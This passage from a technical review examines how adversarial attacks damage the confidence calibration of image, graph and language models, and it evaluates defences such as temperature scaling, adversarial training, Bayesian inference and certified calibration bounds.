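| None | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.019 → 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 → 0.643 | 0.014 → 0.347 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 0.068 → 0.617 | 0.025 → 0.319 | 0.028 → 0.468 |
| Splines | 0.020 → 0.681 | 0.019 → 0.104 | 0.018 → 0.129 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 → 0.431 | 0.038 → 0.079 | 0.017 → 0.160 |
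| Misleading outputs | 0.038 → 0.225 | 0.061 → 0.100 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 → 0.218 | 0.026 → 0.065 | 0.019 → 0.097 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images but very little protection against attack on any dataset. Splines gave the best calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images but the worst under attack. Two other methods change the training instead. One penalises the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the other seeks flat regions of the loss. Both still had an ECE of about 0.61 on attacked CIFAR-100 images.

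Adversarial training helped more, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nine points. Training on the calibration attacks helped less on that dataset, with an ECE of 0.504. Three leading adversarially robust networks had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 under attack, but their ECE was already 0.14 to 0.19 on clean images, and they were only 62% to 69% accurate.

"Misleading outputs" is a defence that slightly alters the network's outputs to send a trial-and-error search in the wrong direction. It is well suited to countering Square Attack, which relies on such a search. An attacker with the network's weights could compute gradients from the unaltered outputs, so the low figures may not hold under an adaptive attack.

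Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, has the best results overall. It moves all confidences into the top three or four of 15 bins, so none falls below about 73%. This works because the networks are accurate and the attack mostly lowers confidence. But ECE overstates the method's benefit. If a network is 88% accurate and its labels can't change, reporting 88% confidence on every input gives an ECE of zero under any calibration attack, but doesn't help the user identify wrong answers. Compression scaling partly does the same by narrowing the range of confidences. Under an ordinary attack that changes labels, it would give the wrong labels at least 73% confidence.

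### Why a fixed correction cannot undo the attack

Temperature scaling and splines apply one fixed rule to the network's output. Suppose that clean images with 60% confidence are classified correctly 60% of the time, so the rule should leave 60% unchanged. An attacker then takes images that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence and lowers the confidence to 60% without changing the answers. The rule should raise the confidence on these images to 100%, since the network still classifies them all correctly. But the rule gets the same output in both cases and applies the same correction, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

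The maximum miscalibration attack makes this worse because it reverses the relationship between confidence and accuracy. On clean data, more confident predictions are more accurate, so the fitted rule gives higher adjusted confidence to predictions that started with higher confidence. After the attack, correct predictions have low confidence and wrong ones have high confidence, which only a rule that turned high confidence into low confidence and vice versa could repair. With two classes, dividing the logits by a constant always preserves the order of confidences. A temperature of 2, for example, turns 99% confidence in a wrong answer into 91%, and 55% confidence in a right one into 52.5%. With more classes the order can change a little, because confidence then depends on several logits.

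Fitting the rule on attacked data instead would correct it only for that attack. An engineer who learned to read low confidence as a sign of a correct answer would misjudge clean images, and the attacker could stop attacking or switch direction.

A correction could work in principle if it were matched to how the attacker had changed each input. Multi-domain temperature scaling does this by fitting separate temperatures for clean images, images attacked to lower confidence and images attacked to raise it, then using the network's internal features to predict the right temperature for each image. It did little better than ordinary temperature scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of telling which attack an image had undergone.

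The same argument applies to weight decay to the extent that it only shrinks the logits. Averaging over a posterior, which is not a fixed rule of this kind, fails because the attacker can shift the predictions of all the sampled networks together, as the dropout results show.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network or accounts in a payment system, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted calibration attacks to these networks. The attacker has white-box access but can only add or remove edges at the node under attack, much as a fraudster can add transactions to their own account.

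A graph edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot halve a step that changes the label. A direct adaptation of the image attack failed on 24 of 100 nodes for this reason. Dang and colleagues avoided edges likely to change the label, searched several combinations at once, and replaced the two-class gap with an objective that pushes all the class probabilities towards equality. Their version succeeded on all 100 nodes and lowered confidence by 36 points on average. Changing edges at random lowered it by 24 points, so much of the effect can be achieved without a careful search.

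The attacked networks had already been recalibrated. The table gives ECE for temperature scaling and two graph-specific methods, CaGCN and DCGC, on clean graphs and under the underconfidence attack. CaGCN spreads confidence between neighbouring nodes, and DCGC changes the edge weights.

| Data | Temperature scaling | CaGCN | DCGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 → 0.089 | 0.019 → 0.108 | 0.047 → 0.028 |
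| CoraML | 0.016 → 0.069 | 0.019 → 0.095 | 0.018 → 0.030 |
| PubMed | 0.055 → 0.135 | 0.130 → 0.152 | 0.055 → 0.065 |
| CiteSeer | 0.047 → 0.100 | 0.034 → 0.113 | 0.054 → 0.058 |

DCGC was by far the most stable. The overconfidence attack had a smaller effect and lowered ECE in 6 of 20 tests, as it often did on images.

These values can't be compared with those for image networks. If confidence falls by 36 points and the labels stay the same, ordinary ECE should rise much more than these values do. The experiments probably use the class-wise version of ECE from the paper's proofs, which averages over all classes and gives smaller numbers.

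The paper also argues that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This is right for underconfidence, since the limit, $q - 1/K$, rises with accuracy. The paper's formula for overconfidence, $\frac1K[(K-2)q+1]$, cannot be correct, because it gives $1 - 1/K$ for a perfect classifier, but a network that is always right and always certain has no calibration error. In ordinary ECE the limit is $1-q$, so more accurate networks are less vulnerable to this attack.

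### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can also state its confidence as part of its answer, for example "B, 80%". The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) measures how far small changes to the prompt can lower the stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both far weaker than current models, on medical questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

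One attack on the question lowered stated confidence by 5.8 points and another lowered it by 7.6, averaged over both models, the three sets of questions and the four ways of asking for confidence. These averages combine many questions where confidence didn't change with some where it dropped a lot. The second attack lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions.

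The effect on confidence depended heavily on how the model was asked to report it. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a number, its confidence on the misconception questions stayed within about a point of its original 94% to 95%. When it had to rate each step of its reasoning before giving an overall figure, its confidence started at about 69% and fell by 7 to 13 points. Llama had one of the largest drops on the yes-or-no questions, where its average confidence in direct answers fell from 43.2% to 20.3%.

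These attacks changed answers as well as confidence, unlike those on image and graph networks. The attack with the 7.6-point average changed 42% of the originally correct answers and 74% of the incorrect ones. A fall in confidence is therefore not always a fault, because a model should have lower confidence after switching to a wrong answer. The answer changes are arguably more serious than the falls in confidence, since the attacks targeted only confidence. Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the common defences they tried either did not help or made matters worse.

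## Training on attacked inputs and certified bounds on calibration

Neither weight decay nor approximate Bayesian inference uses attacked inputs in training. Adversarial training does. At each step it attacks the current batch of images and then updates the weights $w$ on the result:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\eta,\,y;\,w)\Bigr].$$

Training on attacked images should bring a network's confidence on them closer to its accuracy, just as ordinary training does on clean images, because cross-entropy loss penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a network cannot tell certain attacked images apart, and 70% of them are cats and 30% dogs. Predicting "cat" with 99% confidence gives an average cross-entropy of 1.39, while 70% confidence gives 0.61.

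### Robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

In the broadest test, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The paper reports confidence on clean images, under PGD and under the black-box Square Attack. Its main measure is overconfidence, the average confidence on wrong predictions.

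On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the robust networks were less overconfident, on clean images as well as attacked ones. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The AUC figures for two CIFAR-10 architectures measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
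| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Adversarial training costs a little on clean images and gains a great deal under PGD. The ordinary CIFAR networks had a weight decay of 0.01, twenty times the value in the networks that Obadinma and colleagues attacked, and they were confidently wrong all the same. (The learning rate also affects how strongly decay acts, so the two settings may differ by less than a factor of twenty.)

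The ECE figures in the same study are harder to use. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the reported average is 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. A network that is 95% accurate and about 95% confident in its right answers cannot have an ECE much above 0.10, so 0.67 cannot be ECE in the usual sense. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the robust networks show no improvement, with a reported average of 0.23 against 0.22 for ordinary networks. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE means little when a network gets almost everything wrong.

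They also found that ordinary CIFAR networks matched or beat the robust ones in accuracy under Square Attack, and concluded that adversarial training overfits to the kind of attack used in training. A weak attack could also produce this pattern. On ImageNet, Square Attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 11.5%, but a robust one's only from 63.9% to 56.6%.

### How much of the effect is just lower confidence

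A network can become less overconfident by lowering its confidence on everything, and adversarial training does some of this. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured calibration error before and after four attacks that change confidence but not the label. They used a version of ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin:

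| Data and budget | Training | Clean | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | Adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the attack's damage to calibration on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it worsened calibration both before and after the attack. An attack that only raised confidence reduced the calibration error of both adversarially trained networks, from 20.7% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0% to 0.9% on ImageNet, so they were apparently underconfident to begin with.

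Part of the drop in overconfidence therefore comes from a general lowering of confidence, which weight decay or a higher temperature can also produce. This lowering does not seem to be the only effect, since rescaling the logits leaves the order of confidences almost unchanged and could not raise the AUC from 0.09 to 0.96.

### Training for low confidence under attack

In ordinary adversarial training, a network learns to label attacked images correctly. In 2020, Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which uses a different target. As Grabinski and colleagues describe it, the target for a clean image puts all the probability on the true class, while the target for an attacked image spreads it evenly, so each of ten classes would get 10%. The system can then reject attacked images with an ordinary confidence threshold, so the method aims at selective prediction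 and does not try to label attacked images correctly.

This method does little for calibration on clean data. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured a clean ECE of 2.37% on CIFAR-10, against 2.49% for an ordinary network, and a worse result on CIFAR-100, 7.95% against 6.11%. A training method can thus target confidence under attack without improving clean calibration, which is the reverse of what weight decay does.

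The method also does not protect against an attacker who wants valid inputs rejected. Cheng, Modi and colleagues object in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) that it deals with overconfidence but neglects underconfidence. Their paper is a draft whose main results tables are still blank. In their example, changing each pixel by at most 0.03 cut an ordinary network's confidence in a correctly labelled photograph of a Samoyed from 40.1% to 2.3%. This attack might be even easier against a network that has learned to lose confidence on altered images.

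Qin and colleagues themselves used attacks as a measuring tool. They found the smallest change that altered the label of each clean test image, sorted the images by the size of that change, and split them into ten equal groups. The images that were easiest to attack were generally the most overconfident, while the hardest had an ECE near zero. (On ImageNet the very easiest group was an exception, with fairly good calibration.)

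Their training method builds on label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the true class with something lower. With $Z$ classes and smoothing $s$, the true class gets $1-s+s/Z$ and every other class gets $s/Z$. They sort the training images into groups by how easy they are to attack, and after each epoch they adjust the true-class target $t_r$ for group $r$ using the matching group of validation images:

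$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,\bigl(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r\bigr).$$

If validation images in a group average 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the target falls by one percentage point. Easily attacked images end up with softer labels.

This reduced ECE from 2.49% to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.11% to 2.27% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, ECE fell from 16.7% to 6.4%, about as low as with an ensemble of five ordinary networks. But the network trains only on clean images, and the main experiments test it on clean, corrupted and unfamiliar images, not attacked ones. These experiments therefore show that information about attacks can improve calibration on other images, but not that the improvement holds under attack.

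### Bad calibration that looks like robustness

Any comparison of training methods under attack has to account for a confound that Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then divided its logits by a very small temperature. This raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Accuracy under attack appeared to triple, even though dividing the logits this way cannot change the label the model gives to any input.

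The attacks swap words or characters and measure how the probabilities change. If the two logits differ by 4, a swap that reduces the difference by 1 lowers confidence from 98.2% to 95.3%, which shows that the swap helped. When the logits are multiplied by ten, the same swap moves the difference from 40 to 30 and confidence stays at 100% to ten decimal places, so the search gets almost no information about which swaps help. Numerical overflow in the faulty Bayesian tests had a similar effect.

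An attacker can undo this easily. They copy the model, fit a temperature on clean validation data to restore sensible confidence, build the attack on the copy, and then use the altered text against the original. These are the accuracies before and after that step, for three attacks on words or characters:

| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
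| Same model, extreme confidence | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| The same, attacked through a rescaled copy | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Adversarial training (DDi) | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| The same, attacked through a rescaled copy | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

The DDi rows matter most because that model's overconfidence was unintended. DDi is a published adversarial training method, and its gradient normalisation step raised the model's confidence to 99.97%. Nearly all of the model's apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker corrected for this overconfidence.

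Extreme underconfidence can also disrupt an attack. When Raina and colleagues used a very high temperature to lower confidence to 50.00007%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose to 32.2%. Fitting the temperature on clean data did not fix this, but searching for the temperature that made the attack most effective lowered accuracy to 22.0%.

A network trained without weight decay tends to have larger logits, so an attack that doesn't account for logit size may fail more often on it than on one trained with decay, for reasons unrelated to its decision boundaries. A fair test would first match the two networks' temperatures, as Tanay and Griffin did with LeNet.

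A high temperature during training can improve accuracy under attack. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 while training, which forces the network to learn weights that separate the classes more widely. Even after the attacker's correction, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug.

### Bayesian models that include the attacker

A Bayesian network can also learn from attacked inputs if they enter the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that scores how well given weights explain the data. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, replace the probability of the true label at $x$ with its lowest value anywhere within the budget:

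$$p(y \mid x,w) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Bigl[\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \hat p_y(x';w)\Bigr].$$

The average is over a chosen distribution of budgets, for example half the probability on $\varepsilon=0$ and half on $\varepsilon=0.1$. Network weights then get high posterior probability only if they classify the whole neighbourhood of each training image correctly. The change works with both HMC and variational methods.

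Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so they calculate a value that is certainly no higher. Interval bound propagation follows the range of values each unit could take. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, then before the activation function the outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r .$$

For a single output and a half-width of $\varepsilon$ on every pixel, $r'$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the same shift that FGSM causes in logistic regression. At the last layer the method takes the lowest possible logit for the true class and the highest for every other class. If the true class still has the largest logit, no attack within the budget can change the label. The bounds are loose in deep networks because they allow every unit to reach its extreme at once, even though there may be no single input that causes this.

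Averaging such bounds over posterior samples gave certified accuracies of up to 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1/255$. Feng and colleagues later found that the code released with this method made gradient attacks too weak. This error does not affect the certified accuracies, which do not depend on finding an attack. But the perturbation budgets are small, and the one for CIFAR-10 is an eighth of the usual 8/255.

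The framework of Arce and colleagues swaps the worst case for an average over attacks the adversary might plausibly make, to reflect uncertainty about the adversary. These are their results on MNIST at a Euclidean budget of 2, where the last two columns give the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better):

| Training of the Bayesian network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Loss, clean | Loss, PGD |
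|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Half one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Half one-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture of several attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Half attacks made by a second network | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |

The likelihood improves a lot, but mostly because the network makes fewer mistakes. With the mixture of attacks, the network still mislabels 30% of the attacked digits. If the other 70% have as low a loss as clean digits, the mistakes have an average loss of about 9, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in ten thousand for the true class. The network is still highly confident in its mistakes, though less so than before.

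Arce and colleagues also tried leaving training unchanged and inferring, at test time, which training images an attack could have turned into the altered image. The better version kept 81% accuracy under PGD, but its probabilities were poor even on clean digits, where its loss was 3.46, compared with 4.10 under attack.

Every network in the table is a variational Bayesian one, including the first, which PGD reduces to 6%. The networks differ in their training data, and that accounts for the rise to 70%. Wicker and colleagues likewise compared their likelihood with the standard one and found that it doubled the largest radius they could certify. Neither comparison shows that posterior averaging contributed to the gain. It might still add something, but testing that would require an ordinary network trained on the same attacks, which Arce and colleagues do not include.

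Their "half one-step attacks" row is also a weak substitute for standard adversarial training, which normally uses attacks with many steps. The gap between 14% and 67% may be due more to the dangers of one-step training than to the benefits of modelling the adversary's uncertainty.

### From bounds on confidence to a bound on calibration

The calibration error measured in an attack experiment is a lower bound on the worst-case error, since a better attack may produce a larger one. A certificate gives a proven upper bound that holds for every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet.

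The method of Emde and colleagues starts from randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance $R$, the cloud of noisy copies moves by $R$ too. The old and new clouds overlap, so the average can only change so much. Earlier work had turned this into limits on the smoothed confidence $z$. Leaving sampling error aside, after any attack of size $R$ it stays between

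$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z) - R/\sigma\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z) + R/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $z = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$, confidence must stay between 78% and 96%. Averaging over a posterior gives no such guarantee, because the overlap argument needs noise on the inputs.

The next step is to combine the ranges for individual predictions into a bound for a whole test set. This is easy for the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score is worst when confidence is at the bottom of its range for every right answer and at the top for every wrong one.

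ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score because errors within a bin can cancel. For example, suppose an attacker can move the confidence of one right answer between 0.60 and 0.80 and that of one wrong answer between 0.50 and 0.65, and the bins are 0.1 wide. The Brier score is worst when the right answer has confidence 0.60 and the wrong answer has 0.65. Both then fall in the same bin, where average confidence is 0.625 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.125. If the attacker instead lowers the wrong answer's confidence to just under 0.60, the two answers fall in separate bins and the ECE rises to about 0.50.

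Emde and colleagues therefore search jointly over the bin for each prediction and the confidence within that bin. This is a mixed-integer program, and their solver may not find its maximum, so the result is an *approximate* certificate that could be lower than the true worst case. The inequality behind the worst-case limit on ECE gives a strict bound by averaging the largest possible gap for each prediction and ignoring the bins. This bound is simpler but can be much looser.

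They certified smoothed networks on CIFAR-10 after standard adversarial training, and again after fine-tuning on inputs chosen to damage calibration. For each radius, these are the best results among networks whose certified accuracy came within three points of the highest:

| Radius R | Certified accuracy | Calibration bound, adversarial training | Calibration bound, best fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
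| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The bounds are informative only at small radii. At a radius of 0.50, the calibration error could be as high as 49%. Even this radius is small, because changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. Fine-tuning helped at the larger radii on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it gained only one or two points.

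The bound also covers only predictions whose labels are certified at the given radius, so it leaves out the most vulnerable inputs. At $R = 1$ it excludes a large share of the test set, and an attacker may be able to make the network confidently wrong on those images without violating the certificate.

### Medical images without retraining

Smoothing requires thousands of passes per image and usually a network trained on noisy inputs. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid both. Their method takes any trained classifier and bounds the calibration error in each confidence bin $k$ by a sum of three terms:

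$$\text{error}_k \;\le\; \underbrace{|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k|}_{\text{measured on clean data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2m_k}\ln\tfrac{2}{0.05}}}_{\text{sampling error}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_k R}_{\text{effect of the attack}} .$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of images in the bin, and $L_k$ is the steepest slope of confidence at any of them. With 100 images, a slope of 2 and $R = 0.1$, the last two terms add 0.14 and 0.20.

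On eight medical image datasets, with vision transformers of three sizes, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins under noise and four standard attacks. Using the calibration measured on perturbed images as the bound worked in fewer than half. The bounds were loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the error measured on the test set. On three further datasets, whose test images differ from the training images, the bound often failed. With a ResNet-18, it held in only 23% of bins under PGD.

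The bound fails in 10% of bins while allowing for only a 5% chance of error, so it isn't strict. One reason is that it uses the slope at the image itself in place of the steepest slope anywhere within the budget, which is the same straight-line approximation that FGSM makes. Another is that the sampling term doesn't account for labels that an attack flips. The method is weakest where confidence is most extreme. A network that is 99.99999% confident has almost no slope at the clean image, so $L_k R$ is close to zero even if its confidence could fall sharply a short distance away.

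## Explanations for the failure, tested against the evidence

There are four possible explanations for why networks whose confidence is reliable on clean data make confident mistakes under attack. They are compatible, but they imply different remedies and don't apply equally to weight decay and approximate Bayesian inference.

| Explanation | Weight decay | Bayesian averaging | What should help |
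|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration is an average, and an attacker picks the worst inputs | Applies | Applies | Training on attacked inputs |
| Networks that learn from the same data share weaknesses | Applies to the errors of the single network | Applies, and makes the samples agree | Removing fragile features |
| The approximation to the posterior is poor | Does not arise, since there is only one network | Applies | More accurate sampling |
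| The prior or the model is wrong | Applies in part | Applies | A better prior, or a model that includes the attacker |

### An average says little about the worst case

Suppose a network gives every answer 95% confidence and gets 95% of them right, so its calibration error is zero. If an attack then cuts its accuracy to 5% and leaves its confidence at 95%, the error rises to 0.90. Both figures can be true of the same network because they are measured on different inputs.

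The average can also hide an ongoing attack. If the attacker alters a share $\pi$ of the inputs, the error over all inputs is $0.90\pi$. If 1% of inputs are attacked, the error is 0.009, which an engineer would take for excellent calibration.

If this explanation is right, good calibration on clean data should give no guarantee after any change in the inputs, including changes that nobody designed to do harm. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this case, which lies between clean and attacked data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 test images and measured the ECE of a 20-layer ResNet on each of the 80 results:

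| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Calibration worsened for every method as distortion increased, and the methods that did best on clean data were often not the best on distorted data. On advertising-click data distorted by replacing category labels with random ones, temperature scaling did worse than no correction (a median of 0.113 against 0.097). On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but held up best when the digits were rotated or shifted. Gillis and Trappenberg still list calibration under shift as an open research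 direction in 2026.

More accurate inference doesn't remove the problem either. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-20 sampled with HMC beat an ordinary network by more than five percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images. On heavily pixelated images, it scored 44%, while the ordinary network scored 69%.

The average-case argument is correct and applies equally to weight decay and Bayesian averaging, but it is incomplete. Dropout, variational inference and ensembles all kept part of their advantage under distortions such as blur, whereas PGD removes nearly all of it. The difference is that blur ignores the network's weights, while an attacker searches the permitted changes for the one that most harms this particular network. The argument explains why such a search can succeed, but not why it succeeds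 so close to almost every image, or why posterior samples then agree on the wrong answer.

### Fragile features that every network learns

One answer is that the attacker exploits patterns that really do predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the attacker's worst change:

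$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A fragile feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn both fragile and robust features.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images until an ordinary network put each one in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a faintly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled a cat. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs. It got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were chosen at random. It still got 43.7% right when each original class always received the same wrong label, even though relying on what a person can see in the images would then give the wrong answer. Random guessing would get 10%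 right. The alterations must therefore contain information about cats that holds for real cats, and not just exploit a quirk of the attacked network.

A small example shows why posterior averaging can't help against this. It follows the setting that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, two classes with Gaussian features. Let the first feature average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Let the second, independent of it, average ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For equally common classes, the correct logit is

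$$z = 2x_1 + 80x_2 ,$$

where each coefficient is twice the feature's mean divided by its variance. This classifier is 98.7% accurate and perfectly calibrated, and no other classifier is more accurate. A typical input from the first class, (1, 0.1), has a logit of 10. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 moves it to (0.8, −0.1), where the logit is −6.4 and the classifier is 99.8% confident in the wrong class.

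With unlimited data, every sample from the exact posterior over these weights would be this same classifier. The samples would all make the same mistake, and their mutual information would be zero. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data could remove, and none would remain about whether the fragile feature is useful.

Weight decay has a better chance of helping in this example. The fragile feature varies on a small scale, so relying on it takes a weight of 80, which a strong penalty discourages. Decay turns the weight vector towards (1, 0.1), the direction between the class means, and the resulting classifier labels the attacked input correctly but is only 84% accurate. In a deep network, many layers can amplify a faint pattern together, so relying on it may incur a much smaller penalty. This could be one reason why weight decay protects deep networks less than linear models.

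If networks share fragile features, attacks should carry over between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images built from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. Posterior samples behave similarly. Carlini and Wagner's attack, built using a few dropout masks, also worked on new ones. Feng and colleagues used a PGD attack that drew only ten posterior samples at each step, yet it defeated the average of 100 samples. Their HMC samples may have been close together, though, because the sampling was brief.

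Shared features don't account for every attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one CIFAR-10 network and measured how far the resulting images moved the averaged prediction of four others, identical except for their random starting weights. They expressed this movement relative to the usual distance between natural images of the two classes. A value near one means that the attack also changes the class for the other networks, and a value near zero means that it exploits a weakness specific to the first network. Under the weakest attacks, a large share of the successful examples exploited such weaknesses, but past a certain attack budget most did not.

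Random image changes also usually undo attacks that rely on these blind spots. Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial examples. Among examples built not to transfer, 3.9% kept the attacker's label and 85.7% returned to the original class. Among ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255, 95.1% kept the attacker's label.

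Averaging over different networks should therefore help against the smallest perturbations but not against larger ones. The results of Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on the confidence of an ensemble followed this pattern. An attacker who targets the average can also look from the start for weaknesses that the networks share, which Crawford and colleagues did not do in their attack.

Another experiment supports the theory less well than it first seemed to. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set restricted to the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave good robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the restricted set still contained fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some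 fragile features are entangled with robust ones, which might make them hard to remove.

### Approximations that miss uncertainty between clusters

Defenders of the Bayesian approach have usually blamed the approximation. The clearest theoretical support comes from *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019), which considers a regression network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and data in two separate clusters. A sensible model should have low uncertainty at the clusters and higher uncertainty in the gap between them. The paper proves that two common approximations can't do this, however well they are trained.

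The proof for Monte Carlo dropout is short. With the first layer fixed and no dropout on the inputs, the output is a weighted sum of hidden units, $\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x)) + b$, where $\psi$ is the ReLU function and each $a_i$ is linear in $x$ apart from a constant. The approximation treats the output weights as independent, so the variances add:

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b] .$$

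A sum of squared ReLUs curves upward or is flat. Dropout's variance is such a sum, so on a straight line between two points it can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. For mean-field variational inference, the limit on certain lines, such as those through the origin, is the sum of the two end values. If the variance is 0.01 at two clusters on such a line, it can reach at most 0.01 between them with dropout and 0.02 with mean-field inference. Correlations between the weights could remove the restriction, but both methods leave them out.

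Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed much more uncertainty in the gap between clusters of training data than at the data. The Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network did too, so the failure comes from the approximation. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a linearised Laplace approximation also does far better in the gap than mean-field inference.

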